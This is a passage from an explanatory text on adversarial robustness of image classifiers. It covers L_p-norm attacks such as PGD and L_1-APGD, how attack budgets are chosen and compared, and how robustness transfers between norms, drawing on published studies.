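The approximation gets worse as the perturbation grows. Stronger attacks therefore take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. A step can end outside the ball, in which case the program moves to the nearest point inside it, measured in straight-line distance. This move is a projection, and the whole procedure is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The name comes from optimization, where the aim is usually to lower a function. Here the steps raise the loss.)

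The next table shows the step for each norm and the result of projecting the perturbation (1.2, 0.6, 0.1) when k = 1. The table does not yet account for the valid range.

| Attacker | Direction of the step | Perturbation after projection |
|---|---|---|
| p = ∞ | the sign of each entry of g | (1, 0.6, 0.1) |
| p = 2 | g itself, scaled to length 1 | about (0.89, 0.45, 0.07) |
| p = 1 | only the entry of g with the largest absolute value | (0.8, 0.2, 0) |
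| p = 0 | no standard small step | (1.2, 0, 0) |

For p = ∞, projection cuts any change larger than k back to k. For p = 2, it shrinks all the changes by the same factor. For p = 1, it subtracts the same amount from the absolute size of every change and sets any change smaller than that amount to 0. The program picks the amount that leaves a total of k, which is 0.4 in this example. Setting small changes to 0 is one reason L_1 attacks tend to produce sparse perturbations, in which most entries are 0.

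For p = 0, projection keeps the k largest changes and undoes the others. Small gradient steps suit this attacker poorly because its most useful moves are often jumps across a feature's whole range, and the gradient only predicts what happens close to the current point.

The L_1 step also has the practical drawback of changing only one feature at a time, so an attack that starts from the original image and runs for 100 steps can change at most 100 values. SLIDE, an L_1 attack that Tramèr and Boneh published in 2019, instead changes the 1% of values with the largest gradients at every step.

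### Keeping the manipulation inside the valid range

A(x) contains only valid instances, so for an image it is the part of the L_p ball inside [0,1]^d, the set of all lists of d numbers between 0 and 1.

For p = ∞, the budget and the valid range limit each feature separately, so a program can apply one limit after the other and still get the exact projection. With a budget of 8/255, the range only affects values within 8 levels of either end.

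Croce and Hein point out that the range of allowed colour values matters most for p = 1, because the usual L_1 budget is much larger than the others. At a corner of the L_1 ball with k = 12, one colour value has changed by 12, but no value can change by more than 1. Every corner is therefore invalid, and so is the one-feature step to a corner.

Croce and Hein worked out the best valid step. The attacker sorts the features from largest to smallest absolute gradient, then pushes each in turn to the end of its range until the budget runs out. With w = (4, 2, 1, 1), k = 1 and every feature at 0.5, the attacker can raise the first feature by only 0.5 and uses the remaining 0.5 on the second. The score rises by 2 + 1 = 3, compared with 4 when the first feature had room for the whole budget.

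If pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each can move by 0.5 on average in the direction the attacker wants. A budget of k therefore covers changes to about 2k values. For k = 12, the attacker changes roughly 24 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. An attacker following the formula that ignores the range would change only one.

Projection has a similar problem. Earlier L_1 attacks projected onto the ball first and then clipped the result to the valid range. This always gives a valid manipulation, but it can leave most of the budget unused. Suppose x = (0.9, 0.5), the budget is 0.5 and a step has produced the perturbation (1, 0.4). Projecting onto the L_1 ball gives (0.5, 0). The first feature has only 0.1 of room, so clipping leaves (0.1, 0), which uses a fifth of the budget. The nearest valid perturbation in the ball is (0.1, 0.4), which uses all of it.

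An attack that projects in two stages therefore has trouble reaching some parts of A(x), and a classifier may appear robust because the attack did not search those parts. Croce and Hein showed that a program can compute the exact projection about as quickly as the projection onto the L_1 ball alone. They used it in a new attack, L_1-APGD, which also adjusts how many values it changes at each step.

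They compared L_1-APGD with SLIDE on 12 CIFAR-10 classifiers, allowing 100 steps and a budget of 12. L_1-APGD found a lower robust accuracy on 11 of them. The largest gap was on a classifier whose robust accuracy was 48.8% under SLIDE and 37.1% under L_1-APGD. The projection accounts for only part of such gaps, since adding it to SLIDE improved that attack only slightly.

The choice of attack also affects training. In adversarial training, developers attack the training examples and teach the classifier to label the attacked versions correctly. According to Croce and Hein, an earlier group used an ordinary L_1 attack for this and got less than 8% robust accuracy at a budget of 12, while training with L_1-APGD gave about 60%. Croce and Hein were not sure why, but they suspected that the ordinary attack always changes about the same number of values, so the classifier learns to resist only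 perturbations of that kind.

### Values of p between 1 and 2

L_p balls can also be defined for values of p other than 1, 2 and ∞. For p between 1 and 2, the best perturbation against a linear score changes feature i in proportion to |w_i|^(1/(p−1)). If one feature has twice the weight of another, it gets twice the change at p = 2, four times the change at p = 1.5 and about ten times the change at p = 1.3. At p = 1.1 it gets 1,024 times the change, so nearly all of the change to the two features goes to the one with the larger weight.

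Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, tested what this does to images. They wanted perturbations that are both sparse and smooth (neighbouring pixels change by similar amounts), because earlier work had linked both properties to changes that are hard for people to see. They varied p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05 and attacked nine image classifiers on four datasets. Five were convolutional networks, which build up their answer from small patches of the image, and four were transformers, which can combine information from distant parts of the image.

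Because the same budget k has a different effect at each p, they set k separately for every classifier, dataset and value of p so that accuracy under attack fell to a third of its normal value. They then scored the perturbations with two measures of sparsity and three of smoothness. One sparsity measure is 0 when all entries have the same size and 1 when only one entry is nonzero. Two of the smoothness measures are based on how much a perturbation changes when it is blurred or loses its fine detail.

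They rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 and called a value of p optimal if it maximized the lowest of the five scores. The optimal values were mostly between 1.3 and 1.5. Those for convolutional networks clustered tightly around 1.3, while those for transformers varied more and were often 1.4 or 1.5. Smoothness stopped improving at about p = 1.4, and sparsity fell fastest between 1.4 and 1.8.

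The scoring method makes an optimum strictly between 1 and 2 likely. Smoothness generally rises with p and sparsity generally falls, so after rescaling, each end of the range tends to have at least one score near 0. The exact location of the optimum and the fact that it differs between kinds of network are more informative. Duhme and colleagues also didn't ask people whether perturbations at p = 1.3 are harder to see.

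They also found that sparsity peaks near p = 1.3 instead of at p = 1. This is weak evidence about the norms themselves, because they used L_1-APGD at p = 1 and a different algorithm, which doesn't work at exactly 1, for every larger p. They ran the second algorithm at p = 1.01 to compare the two, but they give conflicting descriptions of which one produces sparser perturbations. By a count of changed pixels, L_1-APGD's perturbations were less sparse on most classifiers.

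### Do L_1 attacks have to be sparse?

An attacker limited to an L_1 ball may change only a few values or change every value slightly, and might succeed just as well either way. Researchers often describe L_1 attacks as sparse because the corners of the ball and the projection onto it both favour perturbations with few nonzero entries.

*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) combines the L_1 budget k with a cap c on the change to any single colour value. A manipulation δ must satisfy ‖δ‖_1 ≤ k and ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ c, and keep every colour value in the valid range. With c = 1 the cap has no effect. Lowering c rules out concentrated perturbations without changing the total budget.

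They ran three L_1 attacks on six ordinary classifiers, which makes 18 settings. The budget was 4 for the small CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images and 20 for the larger ImageNet images. In each setting they tried caps from 64/255 down to 2/255 and looked for the lowest one at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate.

A cap of 32/255 or lower was enough in all 18 settings, and the median was 8/255. At the selected caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, partly because the selection rule required at least 95%, so the low caps are more informative than that percentage. The typical size of the largest single change fell by a median of about 80%. The effective number of changed values, which equals n when a perturbation is spread evenly over n values, nearly tripled.

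On ImageNet, for example, L_1-APGD fooled a standard convolutional network on 89% of the images the network had classified correctly, and on 85% with a cap of 4/255 on the change to each value. Shirian and colleagues also checked whether the capped perturbations looked different only because they used less of the budget. For each successful capped perturbation, they reran the uncapped attack on the same image with the same total change. The median largest change was 0.46 without the cap and 0.016 with it, and the effective number of changed values rose from about 215 to 1,770 with the cap.

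So "sparse" describes the perturbations that L_1 attack programs usually find, not everything an L_1 attacker can do or what the attacker needs to succeed. A defence that only looks for a few large changes could miss other L_1 attacks that work almost as well. The capped perturbations are still fairly sparse, though, since an ImageNet picture has about 150,000 colour values and 1,770 is little more than 1% of that.

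The attacker has to take the cap into account while searching. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, Shirian and colleagues took finished perturbations from the uncapped attacks and cut any change above 16/255 down to that cap. The success rate dropped to 47% for L_1-APGD and to 4% for FMN, another attack. When the same attacks searched within the cap from the start, both succeeded about 92% of the time. Cutting down a finished perturbation leaves part of the budget unused, and an attack that accounts for the cap during the search can use that part to change other values.

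Each success rate is relative to the same program's success rate without a cap, which weakens the comparison. Lowering the cap only removes options, so a perfect attack could never do better with a lower cap, but L_1-APGD sometimes did. Against a transformer on ImageNet, it succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. The uncapped attack had evidently missed many manipulations that work. In a separate test on the convolutional network, running the attack five times per image instead of once reduced a similar gap from 4 percentage points to 2.

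Adversarially trained classifiers gave more varied results. Shirian and colleagues ran two of the attacks on four of them, and the median cap that preserved 95% of the success rate was 64/255, compared with 8/255 for ordinary classifiers. Against Croce and Hein's L_1-trained classifier, L_1-APGD kept 95% of its success rate with a cap of 32/255. Against two classifiers trained to resist L_∞ attacks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, it lost more than 5% of its success rate at every cap they tried. This is probably because L_∞ training makes a classifier resist small changes to every value, so large changes to a few values work better.

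These percentages are often based on few images, because attacks on adversarially trained classifiers rarely succeed at these budgets. For example, SLIDE fooled the L_∞-trained ImageNet classifier on only 6% of images, or about 44 of 731, while L_1-APGD fooled it on 21%. SLIDE kept all of its success with a cap of 4/255, so it seemed to need no large changes on those few images.

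## How is the budget k chosen, and when is it too large?

An attack's success rate depends on both p and the budget k. For a fixed p, the ball for a larger budget contains the ball for a smaller one, so robust accuracy cannot rise as k increases. The robustness curve plots robust accuracy against k, and a paper that reports a single robust accuracy gives one point on that curve.

Suppose classifiers F and G each misclassify one of five test images without any attack. On the other four, the smallest L_∞ perturbations that fool F have sizes 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.08, while the smallest that fool G all have size 0.04.

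| Budget | Robust accuracy of F | Robust accuracy of G |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 8/255 (about 0.031) | 40% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 0% |

A test at 8/255 makes G look twice as good as F, and a test at 0.05 makes it look useless.

### Fixed budgets and smallest perturbations

PGD takes k as given and searches for any error inside the ball, so each run gives one point on the curve of robust accuracy against k. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, so a single run over the test set gives the whole curve. If D(x) is the size of the smallest such perturbation it finds, with D(x) = 0 when the classifier is already wrong at x, the estimated robust accuracy at budget k is the share of test instances with D(x) > k. D(x) can overestimate the true minimum but never underestimate it, so the true curve lies on or below the estimated one.

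Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, turned APGD, an improved version of PGD, into a minimum-norm attack. Their program first estimates the distance to the nearest error from the dual norm of the gradient, much like the formula m/‖w‖_q for a linear score. It then takes gradient steps inside a ball of that radius. If a step produces an error, the program shrinks the radius towards the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far. Otherwise, it enlarges the radius. These adjustments get smaller as the search goes on.

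No single attack finds the smallest perturbation on every image, so Scionis and colleagues combined several attacks and kept the smallest perturbation found for each image. They counted queries, meaning forward and backward passes through the network. They built each combination step by step, each time adding the set of queries that brought the largest improvement per query. They chose the combinations on 17 defended networks and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per network.

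AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, has become the standard test at a single budget. With 12,000 queries, the new combination reduced robust accuracy at least as much as AutoAttack did on all 13 networks under L_2, on 10 under L_1 and on 5 under L_∞. On average, robust accuracy was lower under the combination than under AutoAttack by 1.5 percentage points for L_2 and 0.6 for L_1, but higher by 0.2 for L_∞. The largest gap was on an ImageNet network with an L_2 budget of 3, where robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the combination.

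The new method did even better over whole curves, beating or matching AutoAttack on 13, 12 and 10 of the 13 networks under L_1, L_2 and L_∞ respectively. This comparison is less fair to AutoAttack. Because AutoAttack gives no distances, Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per network and joined the points with straight lines. Where a curve falls steeply and then levels off, these lines lie above it and make AutoAttack look weaker than it is.

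A curve also makes it cheap to reject a bad defence. If a quick attack on a new classifier already gives a curve below the one measured for an established classifier, more queries can only push the new curve lower. In one such case, 4,000 queries were enough to settle the matter. (A better attack on the established classifier could still lower its curve too.)

### Can a ranking do without a budget?

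Scionis and colleagues ranked the networks again at a range of budgets, using AutoAttack. Under L_2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking. Under L_∞, all ten ImageNet networks moved by at least two. Some of these moves mean little, because several networks have nearly the same robust accuracy and a difference of a few images in 1,000 can swap their ranks.

Others are substantial. At the usual L_2 budget of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 network trained against L_1, L_2 and L_∞ attacks together has a robust accuracy of 58.9%, while another trained only against L_∞ attacks has 70.3%. At larger L_2 budgets, the first network has the higher robust accuracy.

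Scionis and colleagues use the area under the curve to rank defences without choosing a budget. They divide it by the area for an imaginary classifier that is as hard to fool on each image as the best network in the collection for that image. The first network scores slightly higher, at 60.4% against 59.5%.

The area equals the average of D(x) over the test set. For F above, it is (0 + 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.05 + 0.08)/5 = 0.036, and for G it is 0.032. The score therefore replaces the choice of a budget with a choice of weights, and an image that needs a perturbation of size 5 counts as much as ten images that need 0.5. A defender whose attacker is limited to 0.5 gains nothing from distance beyond 0.5. Scionis and colleagues advise practitioners to consider which part of the curve matters for their application.

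### The customary budgets

Most image papers test at one of a few standard budgets. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the usual L_∞ budgets are 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The usual L_2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5.

The first two budgets appear in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), in which Madry and colleagues trained an MNIST network against PGD with a budget of 0.3 and a CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. The other two are used in RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks evaluated with AutoAttack.

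Duhme and colleagues observe that researchers often choose the budget arbitrarily and typically justify it by looking at some of the altered images. Once a budget is customary, later work adopts it so that results can be compared, sometimes for quite different images. Khan and Krawczyk (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, attacked systems that look for defects in photographs of industrial products, and used 8/255 because earlier work on such systems did.

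Even there, not every result follows the convention. One of the two earlier defences in their comparison was built and tested for a budget of 2/255, so its score is listed beside scores for attackers with four times that budget.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) analysed all 186 defended networks in the leaderboard's four L_p categories. The newest networks date from 2024.

| Images and attacker | Networks | Mean ordinary accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
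|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L_∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L_2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100, L_∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, L_∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

The best network at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 has a robust accuracy of 75.28%. Its accuracy on unaltered images is 93.6%, about six points below the 99.5% of the best undefended classifier.

Scionis and colleagues tested a smaller selection of networks, which gives some idea of what good defences achieve at the other budgets. Under AutoAttack, the best of their 20 CIFAR-10 networks had 77.1% accuracy at an L_2 budget of 0.5, and the best of their ten ImageNet networks had 53.9% at 4/255.

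Robust accuracy at one budget can be a very misleading description of a network's behaviour in general. For MNIST, which is not among the four categories, *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics* (2018) ran PGD against the network of Madry and colleagues and measured a robust accuracy of 93.71% at the training budget of 0.3, but only 0.02% at 0.4. Madry and colleagues had already reported a sharp drop just beyond 0.3.

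### A budget needs units

Suppose a lender approves anyone with an income of at least €30,000, and an applicant who earns €29,500 considers overstating it. If the income feature is in euros, a budget of 1 lets the applicant add only €1, and the lender still rejects the application. If the feature is in thousands of euros, the same budget lets the applicant add €1,000, and the lender approves it. The same lending rule is therefore robust at this applicant only when income is measured in euros.

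A second feature makes matters worse. Let the other feature be years in the current job, and let the attacker have an L_∞ budget of 2. With income in euros, the applicant can misstate income by €2 and the job by two years. With income in thousands, the limits are €2,000 and two years. No value of k in the new units gives back the old set, since it would have to be 0.002 for income and 2 for years. Rescaling one feature changes the shape of the ball, and a different k changes only its size. (L_0 budgets avoid the problem.)

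A common fix is to divide each feature by its standard deviation in the data, so that k = 0.1 means a tenth of a standard deviation. This puts the features on one scale, but k still doesn't measure what the attacker can do. Adding a few very rich people to the data set raises the standard deviation of income, so the model lets applicants misstate their income by more, even though lenders are no easier to deceive. Separate limits for each feature, like the weights a_i in Lowd and Meek's cost function, describe the attacker more directly.

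Images are simpler because all colour values share one scale, but mistakes are still easy to make. Many networks first subtract an average from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation. An attack on these converted values must divide its budget for each channel by the same standard deviation, as Khan and Krawczyk do. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a budget of 8/255 becomes 32/255. A tester who forgot this step would allow changes of only 2 brightness levels while reporting 8, and would overestimate the network's robustness.

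### How large can k be?

For L_∞ attacks on images with pixel values between 0 and 1, k = 0.5 is too large. Every pixel value is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier can give that grey image only one label, so it can be robust only on images of that class. With ten equally common classes, robust accuracy is at most 10%, which a classifier can reach by always predicting the same class.

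In practice, training breaks down much earlier. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 for PGD training with a small network design:

| L_∞ budget | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8/255 | 46.95% |
| 12/255 | 33.30% |
| 16/255 | 22.29% |
| 32/255 | 11.48% |

At 32/255, about an eighth of the range, the result is barely better than ignoring the image.

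*Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L_1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes retraining the MNIST network with budgets from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Training failed at every budget above 0.3, which the paper calls understandable because the distortion is then "clearly perceptible". However, failed training at a given budget doesn't prove that robustness at that budget is impossible.

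At budgets of 0.5 or more, no method could have succeeded. At 0.4, however, visibility is a poor explanation for failure. MNIST digits consist mostly of black and white pixels, and an attacker with a budget of 0.4 can raise a black pixel only to 0.4 and lower a white one only to 0.6. Rounding every pixel to the nearer of 0 and 1 would therefore undo any such attack on a purely black-and-white image. Real MNIST digits also have some grey pixels at the edges of the strokes, where rounding loses information. *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics* provides further evidence that a defence can work at 0.4. Adding the paper's defence to the network that had fallen to 0.02% gave a robust accuracy of 80.65% at this budget under the strongest attack tested, though a better attack might lower that figure.

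### Overlapping balls

The distance between the classes sets a stricter limit on k, since no classifier can be robust at two differently labeled instances that share a manipulation. Two instances x and x′ always share one if they are at most 2k apart. For p = 1, 2 or ∞, it is the point halfway between them. For p = 0, the attacker can instead start from x and copy half of the differing features from x′, which gives a point that differs from each instance in at most k features.

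Every classifier makes at least one error on each such pair. If a test set of 1,000 images contains 30 of these pairs, with no image in two pairs, no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 97% on it.

The reverse also holds for any finite set of labeled instances. Suppose instances with different labels are always more than 2k apart, and the classifier gives each input the label of the nearest instance in the set. Any manipulation z of an instance x is within k of x. Every instance with another label is more than 2k from x, so it is more than k from z. The nearest instance to z therefore has the same label as x, and the classifier is robust at every instance in the set.

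Computing the distances between all differently labeled pairs in a data set shows whether a budget is too large for that set. If the pairs are all far enough apart, the nearest-instance classifier is robust at the instances it has stored. But it may do badly on new instances, and new instances from different classes may be closer together than any such pair in the data set.

### When a manipulation changes the true label

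A manipulation can also change the true label even when the instances are far apart. Suppose the lender's data contain two applicants, one with an income of €28,000 who deserves a refusal and one with €48,000 who deserves a loan. Their incomes are €20,000 apart, so the balls around them don't overlap with a budget of €9,000. But the ball around the first applicant reaches €37,000, and people with that income qualify for a loan. A lender that is robust at both data points under the constant-label definition has to refuse some of them.

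If every input has a true label, then whenever the balls around two differently labeled instances overlap, the true label changes inside at least one of the balls, because a point in the overlap can't have the same label as both instances. A budget too small to change any true label therefore also prevents such overlaps, but a budget that prevents them may still be large enough to change true labels.

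For images, distance alone doesn't determine whether the true label changes. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) alter a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with an L_∞ size of 240/255. The picture still shows a rose hip after added noise, motion blur or a change in colour saturation, but the fourth change turns it into a picture of something else.

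Any L_∞ ball large enough to contain the first three changes also contains the fourth, which a classifier that is stable on the whole ball misclassifies. Shrinking the ball to exclude the fourth change also excludes the first three. Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that perfect robust accuracy under an L_p model may be neither achievable nor desirable.

Their example uses a budget 30 times larger than 8/255, so it doesn't show that the usual balls contain such changes. But it shows that raising k to cover more harmless distortions eventually forces the classifier to make mistakes.

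Madry and colleagues found a milder case. Their MNIST network was trained against L_∞ attacks but stayed fairly accurate under L_2 attacks with budgets up to 4.5. They printed some of the altered digits and noted that changes this large could confuse even a person. Keeping the original answer is not clearly a success once a digit has become ambiguous.

### Equal numbers under different norms

A budget of 0.5 means different things for L_2 and L_∞, and no single conversion between them works for all purposes. If each of d values changes by k, the perturbation has L_∞ size k and L_2 size k√d. An L_∞ attacker with budget 8/255 can therefore make a perturbation of L_2 size 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image, more than three times the usual L_2 budget of 0.5. But neither ball contains the other, because the L_2 attacker can change a single value by 0.5, or about 127 brightness levels, while the L_∞ attacker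 can change it by only 8.

The budget also depends on image size. If we enlarge an image and its perturbation by replacing each pixel with a two-by-two block of copies, the perturbation looks the same. Its L_∞ size doesn't change, but its L_2 size doubles and its L_0 and L_1 sizes quadruple. An L_2 budget chosen for small images is therefore much stricter on large ones.

Khan and Krawczyk's results illustrate the danger. They tested their defence against an L_2 attacker with a budget of 64/255 and the L_∞ attacker with 8/255. Their score is the probability that the detector rates a random defective product more suspicious than a random sound one, so guessing gives 50%.

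| Collection of product photographs | No attack | L_2, 64/255 | L_∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 97.7% | 93.6% | 76.2% |
| VisA | 89.5% | 84.3% | 61.8% |
| MPDD | 76.3% | 73.3% | 59.4% |

They attribute the difference to the L_2 attacker being "structurally weaker" at "comparable nominal budgets", because all pixels share one L_2 limit while L_∞ lets each pixel use its full allowance.

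However, the budgets are not comparable. The photographs are 448 by 448 pixels and have 602,112 colour values each. The L_∞ attacker can change every value by 8 levels, which is a straight-line distance of about 24.3. The L_2 attacker's budget is about 0.25, roughly a hundredth of that. With it, the attacker can change 64 values by 8 levels each, or all of them by less than a tenth of a level, which is too small a change for an ordinary image file to record.

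An L_2 limit also doesn't force the attacker to spread the change, since this attacker could put all 64 levels into a single value. With an L_2 budget of 24.4, the L_2 attacker could make every change available to the L_∞ attacker, and many more. The attacker is therefore weak because of the chosen budget, not because of the norm. Khan and Krawczyk correctly say that the high scores are no sign of special robustness to L_2 attacks.

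Bunzel likewise calls an L_2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 a weaker threat than 8/255 under L_∞, and points out that defended networks lose less ordinary accuracy in the L_2 category. The two categories contain different networks, so it is fairer to compare the attackers on the same network. The next table does this with measurements by Scionis and colleagues, giving robust accuracy under AutoAttack for three networks, all trained against L_∞ attacks. The budgets for L_1, L_2 and L_∞ are 12, 0.5 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 40, 3 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

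| Network | L_1 | L_2 | L_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, by Engstrom | 4.7% | 59.3% | 51.0% |
| CIFAR-10, by Gowal | 9.1% | 64.2% | 66.5% |
| ImageNet, by Engstrom | 6.8% | 4.3% | 32.2% |

The L_2 attacker is the weakest of the three against the first network but not against the second, and it is the strongest on ImageNet. The images and the network determine which customary budget gives the strongest attacker, so higher robust accuracy under one norm doesn't show that a classifier resists that kind of attack better.

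### Setting the budget by its effect

In their study of p between 1 and 2, Duhme and colleagues made budgets comparable by choosing each one so that accuracy under attack fell to a third of its normal value. For example, a network that is normally right on 90% of images would be right on 30% under attack.

This means fixing a height on the robustness curve and reading off k, the reverse of what a leaderboard does. The method suits their question because all the attacks do the same damage, so differences in how sparse or smooth the perturbations are don't simply come from one attacker having a looser limit.

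If k is chosen separately for each classifier so that the attack removes exactly two thirds of its accuracy, robust accuracy can't be used to rank the classifiers. Their budgets can be compared instead, but only within one norm and one scaling of the features. The budgets also depend on the attack program, because a weak attack needs a larger k to remove the same share of accuracy. Choosing k this way also gives the attacker a bigger budget against a classifier that is harder to fool, while a real attacker's limits don't grow when the defender installs a better model.

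## Does robustness under one norm protect against another?

A defender often can't predict whether an attacker will change a few pixels a lot or every pixel slightly. A classifier that is robust on one ball is also robust on any ball inside it, so robustness under one norm can protect against attacks under another. The extent of this protection depends on which of the other norm's balls fit inside the first ball.

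### Which balls contain which

Let 1 ≤ p ≤ q. For every perturbation δ of d features,

‖δ‖_q ≤ ‖δ‖_p ≤ d^(1/p − 1/q) · ‖δ‖_q.

To prove the left inequality, we scale δ so that ‖δ‖_p = 1. Then every |δ_i| is at most 1, so |δ_i|^q ≤ |δ_i|^p. The q-th powers therefore add up to at most 1, which means ‖δ‖_q ≤ 1. The right inequality follows from the standard fact that the p-th root of the average of the |δ_i|^p can't fall as p grows, which gives ‖δ‖_p / d^(1/p) ≤ ‖δ‖_q / d^(1/q). The left inequality becomes an equality when only one feature changes, and the right one does when all features change by the same amount.

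For balls, this means:

- The L_p ball of radius k lies inside the L_q ball of radius k.
- The L_q ball of radius k lies inside the L_p ball of radius k·d^(1/p − 1/q).

On CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, an L_2 ball needs a radius of about 1.74 to contain the L_∞ ball of radius 8/255, and an L_1 ball needs a radius of 3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 96.4. The usual budgets are much smaller, 0.5 for L_2 and 12 for L_1.

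A proof of robustness at one customary budget therefore gives some guarantee under the other norms, but only for smaller budgets:

| Proof covers | L_1 guarantee | L_2 guarantee | L_∞ guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_1, k = 12 | 12 | 0.22 | 1/255 |
| L_2, k = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 |
| L_∞, k = 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 8/255 |

The L_∞ proof covers a sixteenth of the customary L_2 budget and less than 1/380 of the L_1 budget.

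As expected from these numbers, the perturbations that attacks find overlap little. In *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, Croce and Hein (2019) attacked undefended networks on several image datasets. None of the perturbations from the L_1 attack lay in the L_∞ ball, and none from the L_∞ attack lay in the L_1 ball.

### Inclusions for p = 0

L_0 is a separate case because it ignores the size of each change. If feature values are unbounded, no other L_p ball contains an L_0 ball, since the attacker can change one feature by any amount. If features run from 0 to 1, changing k of them gives an L_1 size of at most k, an L_2 size of at most √k and an L_∞ size of at most 1. A proof of robustness for an L_1 budget of 12 therefore covers every change to 12 colour values, or to four whole RGB pixels. The usual L_2 and L_∞ budgets are too small to cover changing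 even one value from 0 to 1.

A proof of robustness under L_0 guarantees nothing under the other norms unless it covers an attacker who may change every feature, because even a tiny L_1, L_2 or L_∞ ball contains perturbations that change them all. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) defend against L_1 instead of L_0 because an L_1 attacker is stronger at the same budget.

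### What training against one norm achieves

Inclusions between the balls guarantee only a minimum level of protection, and a trained network may do better. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, trained networks of the same small design on CIFAR-10, each against one norm. The last column gives union accuracy, the share of images on which the network is robust against all three attackers.

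| Trained against | No attack | L_1, 12 | L_2, 0.5 | L_∞, 8/255 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_1 | 85.9% | 59.5% | 64.9% | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| L_2 | 88.9% | 25.3% | 68.7% | 27.3% | 20.9% |
| L_∞ | 84.0% | 6.3% | 59.7% | 48.1% | 6.3% |

Training against L_1 or L_∞ gives most of the L_2 robustness that L_2 training gives, far more than the inclusions guarantee. Robustness transfers much less between L_1 and L_∞. Larger networks and extra training data don't fix this. Five stronger L_∞-trained networks had robust accuracies of 51% to 66% under L_∞ but only 5% to 11% under L_1.

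Croce and Hein also ran an L_0 attack on networks with a larger architecture. Robust accuracy was 40.9% after L_1 training, 13.2% after L_2 training and 7.3% after L_∞ training, which fits the inclusions between the balls.

Leaderboards can hide this weakness. Scionis and colleagues point out that existing benchmarks don't cover robustness to sparse perturbations. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench networks under several norms and found that worst-case robustness across the norms was on average 23.5 percentage points below robustness under L_∞ alone. L_∞-trained networks were consistently least robust to the L_1 attacks. Tree ensembles can have the same problem. In *On ℓ_p-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) improved their robustness under other norms in cases where an earlier L_∞ defence had not.

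A weak attack can also make transfer look better than it is. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained an MNIST network against L_∞ attacks with a budget of 0.3. Under an L_2 budget of 2, its accuracy was 78.1% against PGD but 14.0% against an attack that uses only the network's predicted labels. Its accuracy was 11.3% when they used the best of all their L_2 attacks on each image, compared with 8.5% for an undefended network.

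The gap comes from the network's first layer, which learned to ignore pixel values below about 0.3. An L_∞ attacker can't brighten a black pixel enough to change that layer's output. An L_2 attacker can push a few pixels past the threshold, but the gradient is almost zero for pixels below it, so PGD can't use the gradient to find which pixels to change, a problem called gradient masking.

### Can two robustness goals conflict?

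Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data no classifier can resist both L_1 and L_∞ attackers. Their data have two equally likely classes, +1 and −1, and two kinds of features:

- One strong feature, x_0, equals the label with probability p_0 and its opposite otherwise.
- The d weak features are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Their mean is η for class +1 and −η for class −1.

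In the earlier example of many slightly informative features, suppose there are 10,000 weak features with η = 0.05, and p_0 is 95%. A classifier that uses the sign of x_0 is right 95% of the time. An L_∞ attacker with a budget of 0.1 can't change that sign, but an L_1 attacker with a budget of 2 can always reverse it by changing x_0 from 1 to −1 or from −1 to 1. If a classifier averages the weak features instead, the L_∞ attacker can reverse the average, but the L_1 attacker can hardly move it.

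Combining the two kinds of features doesn't help. Suppose the L_∞ attacker starts from an instance of class +1 and shifts the weak features until they look like class −1, while the L_1 attacker starts from class −1 and reverses x_0. Both produce instances in which x_0 is distributed as in class +1 and the weak features as in class −1. These instances are indistinguishable, so any answer that is right for one attack is wrong for the other. The same happens with the classes swapped. The classifier's accuracies against these two attacks therefore add up to 100%, and the average of its robust accuracies against the two attackers is at most 50%, which a classifier that always answers +1 also achieves.

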